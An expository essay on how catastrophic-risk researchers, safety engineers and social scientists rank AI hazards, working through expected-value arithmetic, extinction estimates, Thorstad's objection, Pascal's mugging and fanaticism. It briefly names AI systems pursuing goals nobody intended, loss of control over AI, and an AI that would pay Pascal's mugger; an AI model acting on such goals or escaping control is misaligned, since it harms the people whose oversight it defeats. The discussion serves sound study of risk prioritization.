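# How Different Disciplines Weigh Rare AI Catastrophes Against Frequent Harms

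## How a list of AI hazards becomes a ranking

AI risk prioritization means ranking the possible harms of artificial intelligence by importance, so that governments, companies and researchers can decide which to deal with first. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to compare AI risks, starting from a taxonomy that condenses some 1,725 documented risks into 24 groups. These range from discrimination and fraud to AI-aided weapons and systems that pursue goals nobody intended.

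Researchers often rank the same list of hazards differently. People who study global catastrophes tend to multiply the probability of each harm by its size. Safety engineers tend to set stricter limits on larger accidents, and empirical social scientists tend to count the harms already on record. These habits appear in each field's own documents, though plenty of individual researchers depart from them. The rankings could differ because of values, estimates of probability, or standards for what counts as evidence. Telling these causes apart takes some care, because a finished ranking looks much the same whichever of them produced it.

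### The terms

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as AI-aided fraud or loss of control over an AI system. "Risk" has several meanings. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes four: an unwanted event, the cause of that event, its probability, and the product of its probability and its consequences. Her example of the fourth is a language model that gives wrong medical advice 1% of the time. If the average liability claim is $500,000, the risk in this sense is $5,000 per consultation. Safety engineers define risk more loosely. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the structured safety arguments that AI developers write for their most advanced models, defines it as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. That definition doesn't specify how to combine the two, and much of the disagreement between disciplines is about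 how to do so.

Severity is how bad the harm is if it happens. The simplest way to measure it is to count deaths, but this leaves out harms such as discrimination and lost privacy, which can be serious without killing anyone.

The glossary of the Society for Risk Analysis (2018) defines "frequency" as either the number of events in a unit of time, usually a year, or the expected number. In the second sense, an event that has never occurred can have a frequency of 1 in 100 a year. A probability is the chance that an event happens at least once within some period, called the time horizon. If an event has the same probability p every year, independently of the years before, the probability that it happens at least once in T years is 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ. An event with a yearly probability of 1 in 100 therefore has about a 5% chance of happening within five years and a 63% chance within a century. Saeri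 and colleagues asked their experts about the next five years, reasoning that this was near enough for visible trends to help and long enough for a jump in what AI can do. A hazard that could not arise before 2040 would have a probability of zero over that horizon, however large the harm.

Probabilities also come from different sources. For common events, analysts can estimate a long-run frequency from a record. Where no long record of similar events exists, the probability is subjective and expresses how strongly a person expects the event. In the Society for Risk Analysis glossary, someone who gives an event a probability of 1% is as unsure of it as of drawing a red ball from an urn in which 1% of the balls are red. The glossary also defines subjective probability as the price at which the person would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays one unit if the event occurs. This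 definition works badly for human extinction because no one would be alive to receive the payment.

Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For a single hazard with a fixed death toll, expected deaths per year are the yearly frequency times that toll.

### Three research communities

Catastrophic-risk researchers study events that could kill a large part of humanity, especially existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. No such event has happened, so they have no past cases to count and instead use statistical models, subjective probabilities, scenarios and interviews with experts. Kasirzadeh points out that the data behind the numerical estimates can be scarce or unreliable. Across AI risks more generally, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes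 robust empirical evidence for harms from AI-generated media and software vulnerabilities, but mostly modeling exercises, laboratory studies and theory for dangers that depend on future capabilities. Catastrophic-risk rankings are for people who must choose what to study and prepare for before there is a first case.

Safety engineering developed around reactors, aircraft and chemical plants. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, traces quantified risk assessment to the nuclear and aerospace industries of the mid-twentieth century, where engineers could estimate probabilities from historical failure data. Much less of this data exists for AI systems. One adaptation the paper describes produces bands of risk with stated assumptions instead of single probabilities. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, engineers typically identify the hazards, assess and control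 them, set an acceptable level of risk, and then argue in writing that the system meets it, repeating the process for as long as the system is in use. Engineers rank hazards as a step toward deciding whether a plant or a piece of software is safe enough to run. That decision depends on a tolerability limit, the highest yearly frequency that a regulator or engineer accepts for an accident of a given size. Few AI researchers have adopted these methods so far, which *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) criticizes.

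Empirical social scientists who work on AI study how systems already in use have affected people. Typical findings are that face-analysis software has higher error rates for some groups than for others, or that a hospital algorithm referred too few Black patients for extra care. Their evidence comes from audits, deployed products and the people affected, but it has gaps because many harms are never recorded. Their rankings help regulators and funders direct attention to people who are suffering harm now. Much of this work is called AI ethics, a field that also includes philosophers and computer scientists, so studies that compare "AI ethics" with "AI safety" only roughly compare social scientists with catastrophic-risk researchers.

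With that reservation, two such comparisons support the picture. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) analyzed 3,555 papers and found that ethics research has long dealt with injustice and tangible harm, while safety research has mainly tried to anticipate risks from AI capabilities. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers and reports that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, which measure models rather than people. Direct harms to society come up in 78% of the ethics papers but in just 11% of the safety papers. Part of that gap arises because the study defined ethics papers as research on the harms that AI systems cause to people and groups. This definition affects the figure for automated metrics less, but that figure covers much technical work that has little to do with estimating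 catastrophes.

### Four hazards in three orders

An invented example shows how much the choice of method can matter even when everyone agrees on the facts. Hazard A is faulty AI advice, which causes 500 fatal incidents a year, each killing one person. Hazard B is an AI-caused infrastructure failure that happens once in 100 years on average and kills 10,000 people. Hazard C is an AI-aided pandemic, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 100 million people. Hazard D is human extinction, which has a 1 in a million chance of happening each year and would kill 8 billion people.

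One formula can imitate all three methods:

score = f × Nᵏ

Each hazard's score is f × Nᵏ, where f is the yearly frequency, N is the death toll of one event, and k is the severity exponent. When k is 0, Nᵏ equals 1 for every hazard, so the score is just the frequency. When k is 1, the score is expected deaths per year. When k is 2, large accidents get extra weight.

| Hazard | Frequency per year | Deaths per event | Score, k = 0 | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 2 |
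|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: faulty advice | 500 | 1 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| B: infrastructure failure | 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 million |
| C: AI-aided pandemic | 0.0001 | 100 million | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1 trillion |
| D: extinction | 0.000001 | 8 billion | 0.000001 | 8,000 | 64 trillion |

An exponent of 0 gives the order A, B, C, D. An exponent of 1 gives C, D, A, B, and an exponent of 2 gives D, C, B, A, the reverse of the first. The probabilities are the same in all three columns.

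Engineers use the squared weighting when they set limits on accident risk. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, calls a limit "risk neutral" if the exponent on the number of deaths is 1 and "risk averse" if it is 2. Under the risk-averse limit, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer. The chapter attributes this to public aversion to large death tolls, because people may regard the loss of 1,000 lives in one explosion differently from 1,000 separate deaths in traffic. Squaring the deaths in each accident gives the explosion a score of 1,000,000 and the traffic deaths a combined score of 1,000.

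The exponent k can also take fractional values. Two hazards swap places at the exponent where their scores are equal, which is the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies divided by the logarithm of the inverse ratio of their death tolls. As k rises, the pandemic overtakes the infrastructure failure at 0.5 and faulty advice at about 0.84. Extinction passes faulty advice at about 0.88 and the pandemic at about 1.05. The last swap comes at about 1.17, when the infrastructure failure moves above faulty advice. So the order that expected deaths produce holds only for exponents between roughly 0.88 and 1.05. Above 1.05, which gives large disasters only slightly more than proportional weight, extinction ranks first.

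Expected deaths also mean something different for each hazard. For A, 500 is a fair forecast of deaths in most years. For D, the figure is 8,000 deaths a year, but no year will look like that, because either extinction does not occur or everyone dies. The Society for Risk Analysis says that expected consequences can be informative for large populations and for the risk to an individual, "but not otherwise". An expected value may still be the right basis for a decision about D, but analysts can never check it against experience, as they could check A's figure against a few years of incident reports.

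The example uses figures chosen to make the methods disagree. If the most frequent hazard on a list also killed the most people per event, it would rank first under every exponent in the table.

Many experts also think extinction is far more likely than D assumes. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament that produced an estimate of roughly 3% for human extinction from AI this century. Spread evenly over the remaining years, this is about 4 in 10,000 a year, some 400 times the frequency of D. Extinction would then account for over 3 million expected deaths a year, far more than anything else in the table. Much smaller changes would also alter the order. At an exponent of 1, extinction overtakes the pandemic when its frequency rises from 1 to 1.25 in a million a year, a difference too small for any forecaster to detect.

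Each exponent also only approximates what a discipline does. An exponent of 0 slightly misrepresents social scientists, who do care how bad a harm is. It also doesn't reflect their method of counting records rather than multiplying forecasts. Ten years of good records would contain about 5,000 incidents of A and, with a probability of about 90%, none of the other three hazards. An exponent of 1 comes closer to catastrophic-risk research, but many people in that field also count the future generations that extinction would prevent, which raises the loss from D well above 8 billion lives. Engineers normally build the squared weighting into a limit and then check one facility at a time against it, so they have little use for a single ranking that covers both chatbot harms and human extinction.

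### Ranking hazards and ranking actions

All three orders rank hazards, but a government with a budget has to rank actions, so it also needs to know how much each action costs and how much it helps. Suppose that spending $50 million on better testing of medical chatbots would prevent 40% of the deaths from A, or 200 a year, while spending the same amount on disease surveillance would make C 1% less likely, preventing 100 expected deaths a year. Testing chatbots would save more lives on average, even though C ranks first by expected deaths and A ranks third. With a severity exponent of 2, however, surveillance ranks far higher. The ranking of actions therefore depends on the severity exponent as well as on each action's cost and effectiveness.

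Rules of thumb in risk management often omit this step. As Saeri and colleagues summarize it, the international standard ISO 31000 advises organizations to rank risks by likelihood-weighted impact and allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. For the four hazards above, an organization would devote 54% of its effort to the pandemic, 43% to extinction, under 3% to faulty advice and about half a percent to the infrastructure failure, even if nobody knew how to make extinction less likely. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own results. Their experts judged how dangerous each risk was, without weighing the cost or feasibility of reducing it, and decision-makers might prefer to concentrate on severe risks that the available tools can reduce.

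Scoring each action separately and buying from the top of the list does not fully solve the problem either. In *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, Cox (2009) argues that this procedure fails to achieve the greatest reduction in risk for the money when the effects of different actions are uncertain and correlated, which he says is often the case in practice. Suppose three measures against a pandemic cost the same, and there is money for two. The first and second both stop any virus from one family, which has a 60% probability of causing the next pandemic. The third stops viruses from another family, which accounts for the remaining 40%. Scored separately, the first two measures rank highest, but together they protect against only 60% of cases, the same as either alone. The first and third together protect against all of them. Cox recommends choosing the whole set of actions at once,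 as an investor chooses a portfolio. He finds that actions are ranked individually in homeland security, environmental management and the risk matrices that businesses use.

The distinction bears on one of the best-known complaints in the AI debate, which *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) calls the "Distraction Argument". The complaint is that a focus on unlikely but extreme dangers draws talent, funding and attention away from harms that are already happening, often to marginalized groups. This is a claim about where resources go, though people on both sides tend to argue as though it were about which hazard is worse. To assess it, one would need to know whether a grant withdrawn from work on extinction would go to work on faulty advice or discrimination, and how much it would achieve there. Ranking A above D, or D above A, doesn't settle either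 question.

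## Why expected value puts extinction first

Catastrophic-risk researchers who place extinction at the top of a list of hazards tend to rely on an argument with four premises:

1. Human extinction has a non-negligible probability.
2. Extinction would be more severe than any other hazard on the list.
3. The value at stake grows in proportion to the number of lives.
4. The right order for hazards is the order of their expected losses.

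The philosopher Greaves writes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the possible catastrophes are so large that even a tiny reduction in their probability could plausibly have very high expected value.

The premises don't prove that extinction comes first, because a smaller disaster can have a larger expected loss if it is likely enough. How likely extinction must be to rank first depends on whose lives count. Some researchers count only people alive now, and others also count everyone who might live later.

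### Counting only people now alive

A 10% chance that all 8 billion people now alive die amounts to 800 million expected deaths. All ordinary causes together now kill roughly 60 million people a year, or about 600 million in a decade.

Some people who work on AI safety believe the probability is at least that high. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He also said that current risks are low, as Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, so his estimate is about systems that do not exist yet. A month later, Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put the odds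 at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). His figure implies 4 billion expected deaths, but it has no deadline. He expects human actions over the next two to ten years to determine the outcome, but the deaths could come later.

The same arithmetic gives the value of prevention. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they save over eight million lives in expectation. That figure is correct if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point. If it means a thousandth of the existing risk, a 10% probability falls only to 9.99%, which saves about 800,000 lives in expectation. Gowers doesn't claim to know how likely extinction is, and until recently he worried more about climate change.

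Critics doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of an AI-caused extinction. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that nobody has observed one and that no field has a track record of predicting one. Yet non-technical readers assume that a percentage from Anthropic's alignment lead is an expert estimate. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning whose own figure is 10% to 20%, has called such numbers a wild guess and a gut feeling. Estimates also vary widely. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, another deep learning pioneer, considers AI doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

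Defenders can reply that a ranking requires at least a rough number, and that extinction stays first even if the estimate is far too high. The AI-aided pandemic in the four-hazard example caused 100,000 expected deaths per decade. Hubinger's estimate would have to be 8,000 times too high for the expected deaths from extinction to fall to that level. This reply works well against someone who only finds 10% too precise, but less well against Gold, because a guess with no evidence behind it could be wrong by a factor of 8,000.

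Irving says he is not claiming precision and that his 50% reflects unresolved fundamental debates. But unresolved debates alone don't imply a 50% probability. Someone equally unsure between extinction and survival would give extinction 50%, while someone equally unsure between extinction, permanent loss of control, a recoverable disaster and no disaster would give it 25%. Irving has other grounds for his estimate, including what AI systems may become able to do and how people are likely to respond.

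A disaster would also not necessarily cause extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people live far apart and in very different circumstances, so some might adapt even to an unprecedented global disaster. They want separate evidence that an initial failure would spread, that attempts to stop it would fail, and that nobody could survive or recover. Suppose the initial failure has a 50% probability, and so does each of these three further steps, given the ones before. The probability of extinction by this route is then about 6%, and other routes would add to the total.

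Some well-known estimates aren't about extinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", so multiplying that by 8 billion deaths would be a mistake. Hubinger and Irving did mean that everyone would die.

When only living people count, extinction is also not much worse than the next-worst disasters. A hazard that killed a tenth of humanity would cause as many expected deaths as extinction if it were ten times as likely. In the four-hazard example, extinction had a one-in-a-million yearly probability and came second to the pandemic. In this version of the argument, ranking extinction first depends on estimates like Hubinger's.

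### Adding future generations

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills 100%. With today's population of 8 billion, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people, and the second would kill about 1% more. Parfit thought the second was many times worse because survivors of the first could rebuild, even if it took centuries, while the second would also prevent every life that might have come later.

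In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many lives that could be. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars and that each could support 10¹⁰ people, for a total of 10²³ people alive at once. Every second of delay in settling the supercluster would then lose more than ten trillion potential lives, and far more if future minds could run on computers.

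Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, although this argument seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible. Human choices might hasten or delay space settlement by years or decades, but galaxies last for billions of years. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so he estimates that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

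Bostrom went further in a 2013 paper, in a passage that Tarsney (2019) quotes in *Exceeding Expectations*. He assumes that a future civilization could support 10⁵² lives and gives this figure only a 1% chance of being right. Reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would still, he writes, be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives (10²⁰ lives). As *Help me understand this expected value calculation* points out, his premises multiply to 10³⁰ lives, so his stated result is too low by a factor of ten billion.

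Toby Ord brought the argument to a wider public in *The Precipice* (2020), where he estimates the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 6, and the risk from AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones at 1 in 10. Ord intends these figures to show the right order of magnitude, according to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*. They cover unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction, so they don't convert directly into deaths. His moral case includes future lives, but he also argues that an existential catastrophe would harm the people alive at the time and betray what past generations built.

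Counting future generations changes the ranking even if humanity never settles space. Suppose humanity would otherwise last 1,000 more centuries, with 10 billion people born in each. Extinction now would prevent 10 trillion lives. If the chance of extinction is one in a million per year, the expected loss is about 10 million lives a year, compared with 8,000 if only people alive today count. A researcher who values future lives this way can put extinction first while thinking it very unlikely.

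### Disputes about the value of those lives

Many philosophers deny that preventing a life is a loss in the way that ending one is. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone, and a person who is never born misses nothing. Bostrom estimates that extinction would cut about 40 years from each living person's life, a harm he places in the same broad range as world poverty, hunger and disease. On this view, reducing the risk would be very important but would not dominate every other concern.

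He adds that if new technology stopped ageing, some people alive today might live to enjoy the vast future he describes, and extinction would take that from them too. But they would have to survive until the technology arrived. Someone with a person-affecting view therefore has a reason to want faster technological development, and has to weigh deaths from old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

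Parfit's best-known reply to person-affecting views concerns a society whose policy of using up its resources leaves its distant descendants much worse off. The policy also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations nobody alive would have been born if the society had conserved its resources. If their lives are still worth living, the policy has harmed nobody, yet most people think there is something wrong with it. This is an awkward result for person-affecting views, but someone can agree that future people deserve a decent life without agreeing that it is bad for them not to exist.

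Extinction could still rank first even if unborn lives are given no value. If Hubinger is right, there is a 10% chance that all 8 billion people now alive will lose about 40 years of life each, which is an expected loss of 32 billion years.

Discounting also limits the value of the future. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher Thorstad (2023) distinguishes two reasons to discount: uncertainty about whether a future benefit will ever arrive, and pure time preference, the view that benefits matter less simply because they come later. Economists commonly discount climate damage by several percent a year. Even at 1%, an endless future with a constant population is worth only 100 times as much as the current year.

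Bostrom's claim that his conclusion survives some discounting holds only if the rate is far below 1% a year or falls toward zero over time. His settled supercluster would hold about ten trillion times today's population, but a 1% annual discount would cancel that factor in about 3,000 years. Even light takes roughly 100 million years to cross the supercluster.

Many philosophers reject any pure time preference because it makes people's deaths count for less the later they are born. At 1% a year, one death today would count as much as 145 equally bad deaths 500 years from now, and it is hard to see why a date of birth should matter so much. This objection doesn't apply to discounting for uncertainty, which is the kind Thorstad uses.

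Bostrom's argument also assumes that value adds up across lives, so that one person's welfare doesn't count for less because many other happy people exist. Someone might instead value human diversity or achievement, and think that the trillionth life adds less of it than the thousandth. Bostrom replies that his conclusion holds if any significant part of what matters does add up, since a small share of an astronomical total is still astronomical. This answers views that mix several values, but not views on which total value has an upper limit.

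Other philosophers compare individual claims one by one instead of adding separate people's losses together. If each person's claim depends on their chance of dying, an extinction risk of one in a million a year gives everyone a weak claim. A patient with a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from faulty medical advice has a stronger one. But if the extinction risk is 10% within a decade, everyone alive has a stronger claim than that patient has from the faulty advice.

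The last premise, that hazards should rank by expected loss, has two standard defenses, which Tarsney sets out. The first is that maximizing expected value will almost certainly outperform any given alternative over a long series of independent choices. A hazard insurer can rely on this, but extinction can happen only once and would end the series. The second is a proof that anyone who meets the conditions that any consistent set of preferences should meet acts as if maximizing the expectation of some measure of value. The proof doesn't require that measure to be proportional to lives. A person could satisfy every condition and still regard 8 billion deaths as less than twice as bad as 4 billion. Ranking by expected deaths therefore needs a separate moral defense.

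### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future lives count in full, that their value adds up, and that expected value is the right guide. He objects that a high risk of extinction shortens the future, which reduces the gain from protecting it.

His simplest model gives every century of human existence the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

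v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20%, this comes to 4v, or only four more centuries. If r is 0.1%, it comes to 999v.

Now suppose that some policy removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, which add up to v/r. The value of the policy is therefore

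f × r × v/r = fv

The risk r cancels out. Halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% is worth half a century, and so is halving it from 2% to 1%. In the second case the policy is a tenth as likely to prevent extinction, but the future it saves is ten times as long on average. A reduction of a fixed size, such as a tenth of a percentage point, is worth less when the starting risk is higher. It is worth 0.005v when r is 20% and 0.5v when r is 0.2%.

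This greatly lowers the result of Bostrom's 2013 calculation. Let v be 8 billion people each living through a full century, or 800 billion years of life. With a 20% risk in every century, a reduction of a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point is worth about one second of one person's life, whereas Bostrom valued it at more than a billion billion lives.

Extinction can still rank first in Thorstad's model. Removing all of this century's extinction risk is worth one full century, whatever r is. By Ord's figures, AI accounts for about 60% of the total risk, so removing its share for this century would save roughly 480 billion expected years of life. A pandemic certain to kill 100 million people, each of whom would have lived another 40 years, would cause the loss of 4 billion years of life. Thorstad allows that reducing existential risk may be quite valuable, but disputes the claim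 that it is astronomically valuable.

He also tries assumptions more favorable to that claim. If the value of each century grows in proportion to its number, so that the tenth is worth ten times the present one, removing a tenth of a 20% risk is worth half of the present century. If value grows with the square of the number, it is worth 4.5 centuries. Under squared growth, the same policy is worth 49,950 centuries if the risk is only 0.2%, so rapid growth raises the value of reducing risk far more for optimists about survival than for pessimists. Lowering the risk by a tenth in every future century, which no known policy could do, is worth five-ninths of a century if the risk is 20%.

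### If the risk falls later

Most defenders of the argument expect the risk to fall below 20% once humanity gets through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils. Thorstad adds this drop to his model. Suppose the risk is 20% for two centuries and 0.1% in every century after that. Removing a tenth of this century's risk raises the chance of surviving the century by 2 percentage points. Humanity then has an 80% chance of surviving the second dangerous century and reaching a future worth 999 more centuries. The reduction is therefore worth about 16 centuries (0.02 × 0.8 × 999), compared with a tenth of a century if the risk stays at 20%.

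The table gives the value of the same policy, in centuries, under different assumptions from Thorstad's paper.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The reply therefore works only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterward is very low. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first person has good reason to spend heavily on protection, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

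Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting such a drop too weak. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser and more united, but a drop from 20% to 0.1% is a 200-fold reduction, and Thorstad argues that uniting the large nations would make existential safety at most 20 times as important to those in charge. Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model predicts that richer societies will spend more on safety. But it assumes that societies spend optimally and that the danger comes from consumption, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technology. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids but would do little against a superintelligent machine. And if new technology is the reason the risk is high now, later technology could raise it further.

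Thorstad sets aside the possibility most relevant to AI, that a superintelligent system might itself manage the remaining dangers and so end the time of perils. Irving's view that the next two to ten years will decide the outcome fits a short dangerous period, but surviving the arrival of such a system would not by itself make later centuries safe. Anyone who answers Thorstad this way has to believe both that AI could kill everyone soon and that, if it doesn't, AI or something else will keep humanity safe for a very long time.

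*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that even a modest chance of reaching near-zero risk keeps the expected value large. Suppose the most favorable case in the table, worth 160 centuries, has a 1% probability, and there is a 99% probability that risk never falls. The policy's expected value is then about 1.7 centuries, 17 times its value under constant risk alone.

More generally, averaging over uncertain risks favors long futures. *Extinction risk and longtermism* considers an extinction rate of 0.1% a year, associated with the economist Nicholas Stern, and a rate at least ten times lower from the economist Yew-Kwang Ng. Humanity's expected future is about 1,000 years at a constant rate of 0.1% and about 10,000 years at 0.01%. Someone who finds both rates equally credible should average these and expect 5,500 years. That corresponds to a constant rate of about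 0.018%, much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's.

A constant 20% risk is itself a very confident assumption, because it makes the probability of surviving a billion years a decimal point followed by more than 900,000 zeros. The philosopher Nick Beckstead considers it overconfident to give survival for that long either a very high or a very low probability. Yet giving it a small probability is easier to defend than choosing any particular figure, and the result depends heavily on the figure. A 1 in 10,000 chance of two dangerous centuries followed by an expected billion years of safety makes the policy worth about 16 centuries. The policy would be worth the same if that chance were a thousand times smaller and the safe future a thousand times longer, so this reply leads to fanaticism, the view that a tiny enough chance of a large enough good can outweigh anything ordinary.

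## Very small probabilities of very large losses

Multiplying probability by severity gives sensible answers when both numbers are moderate. Few people would object to preventing a 10% chance of 1,000 deaths before a 20% chance of 100 deaths. The method becomes contentious when the probability is tiny, because a large enough loss can make the product large for any probability above zero. It is also much easier to imagine a larger loss than to show that its probability is smaller.

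### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging*, the AI safety writer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. That number is too large to write out. Even 3^^^3, which is far smaller, is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) about 7.6 trillion levels tall. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but no probability that a person could sensibly write down is small enough to bring the expected deaths below one.

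The threat should become less credible as the number of people threatened grows, but Yudkowsky worried that its credibility falls too slowly. In a common formal version of Occam's razor, the probability of a hypothesis depends on the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and a very short program can describe 3^^^^3. Replying that the stranger might also kill those people after being paid does not solve the problem. The probabilities of killing them if paid and if not paid would have to be exactly equal, since any difference, multiplied by 3^^^^3, would outweigh everything else. Yudkowsky would not pay, but he could not satisfactorily explain why, and he feared that an AI built to do this arithmetic would pay.

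Bostrom (2009) used smaller numbers in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers the philosopher Blaise Pascal a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet now, the mugger promises to use magic tomorrow to give him extra days of happy life. Pascal values the contents of his wallet at one happy day and thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will deliver. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected return is 100 happy days for a wallet worth one, so Pascal, who maximizes expected value, hands it over.

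Pascal's reasoning commits him to fanaticism. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defines this as the view that, for any probability above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V so large that a chance of V at that probability is better than v for certain. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) includes losses, so that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse. Ranking options by expected value leads to fanaticism whenever value has no upper limit, because a probability p of V beats a certain v as soon as V is larger than v/p.

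The number of possible deaths has an upper limit if only people now alive count. With 8 billion people, a 1 in 8 billion chance of extinction equals one expected death, so at any lower probability a single certain death is the larger expected loss. Catastrophic-risk researchers who count only living people are therefore not fanatics in the strict sense. Those who also count future generations may be, since the number of future people has no obvious limit.

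### Many small steps to a tiny chance

There is a better argument for fanaticism than the fact that expected value implies it. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. That seems a good trade. He then offers to multiply the years by ten again for another 0.1% cut in the probability, and keeps repeating the offer.

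| Trades made | Happy years if the ticket works | Probability that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | about 50% |
| 4,603 | 10⁴⁶⁰³ | about 1% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks better than keeping the previous ticket, yet someone who accepts all 50,000 gives up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that there are only three ways to respond, all of which they find unpalatable. The first is to accept fanaticism, which they call recklessness. The second, which they call timidity, is to hold that at some point a slight drop in probability outweighs any increase in the prize. The third is to deny that A must be better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C.

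The same steps apply to harms. Ten deaths with a probability of 99.9% seem worse than one certain death, a hundred deaths with a probability of about 99.8% seem worse still, and the sequence continues in this way. But if only living people count, the tenth step already requires more deaths than there are people, and its probability is still about 99%. The probability can become tiny only if the possible loss keeps growing far beyond the present population.

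Wilkinson accepts fanaticism. He thinks the intuition that it is absurd deserves little weight, because people judge small probabilities badly. In one study he cites, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. These studies are a reason to distrust intuitions about a 1% risk, but they are weaker evidence that people are wrong to refuse Pascal's mugger, since refusing still seems right after calculating the expected value.

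Accepting fanaticism also creates problems. The St. Petersburg gamble offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds one unit to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite even though every prize is finite. Someone who maximizes expected value would therefore trade any prize they won for a new ticket, even though it is identical to the ticket that won the prize. Beckstead and Thomas show that fanatics face a version of this problem even if they reject expected value. Fanatics also tend to become obsessed with infinity. A fanatical civilization would devote almost all its resources to seeking infinite value, even if it was nearly certain that infinite value was impossible, instead of building a very good finite society.

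### What it costs to refuse

The simplest solution is to limit how much total value is possible. If each additional life adds less value than the one before, and the total can never pass some limit, the mugger cannot promise enough to outweigh the tiny probability of delivering it. But the value of an action then depends on how close the universe already is to the limit. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if great civilizations flourished in remote galaxies long ago, helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty might have only trivial value, which is hard to believe.

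A limit on how bad things can get is even harder to defend. Suppose the badness of N deaths is N/(N + 1 billion), which never exceeds 1. The certain death of 1 billion people, an eighth of humanity, scores 0.5, while a 50% chance of human extinction, or 8 billion deaths, scores about 0.44. The gamble on extinction therefore counts as less bad, although its expected deaths are four times as high. The squared weighting in engineers' accident limits has the opposite effect. A much higher limit would remove this result for the present population, but the same problem would return with larger numbers of future people.

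Another response is to ignore probabilities below a cutoff, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. With a cutoff of 1 in 100,000, a pandemic with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would count. But if 100 different viruses were equally likely to cause it, each separate pandemic would have a probability of 1 in a million, and all of them would be ignored. Beckstead and Thomas fix this by ignoring outcomes at the extreme ends of the range, where the combined probability is below the cutoff, except to break ties. Under their rule, a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough prize still beats any certain good, but if the chance drops to 0.9 in 100,000, the prize can only break ties.

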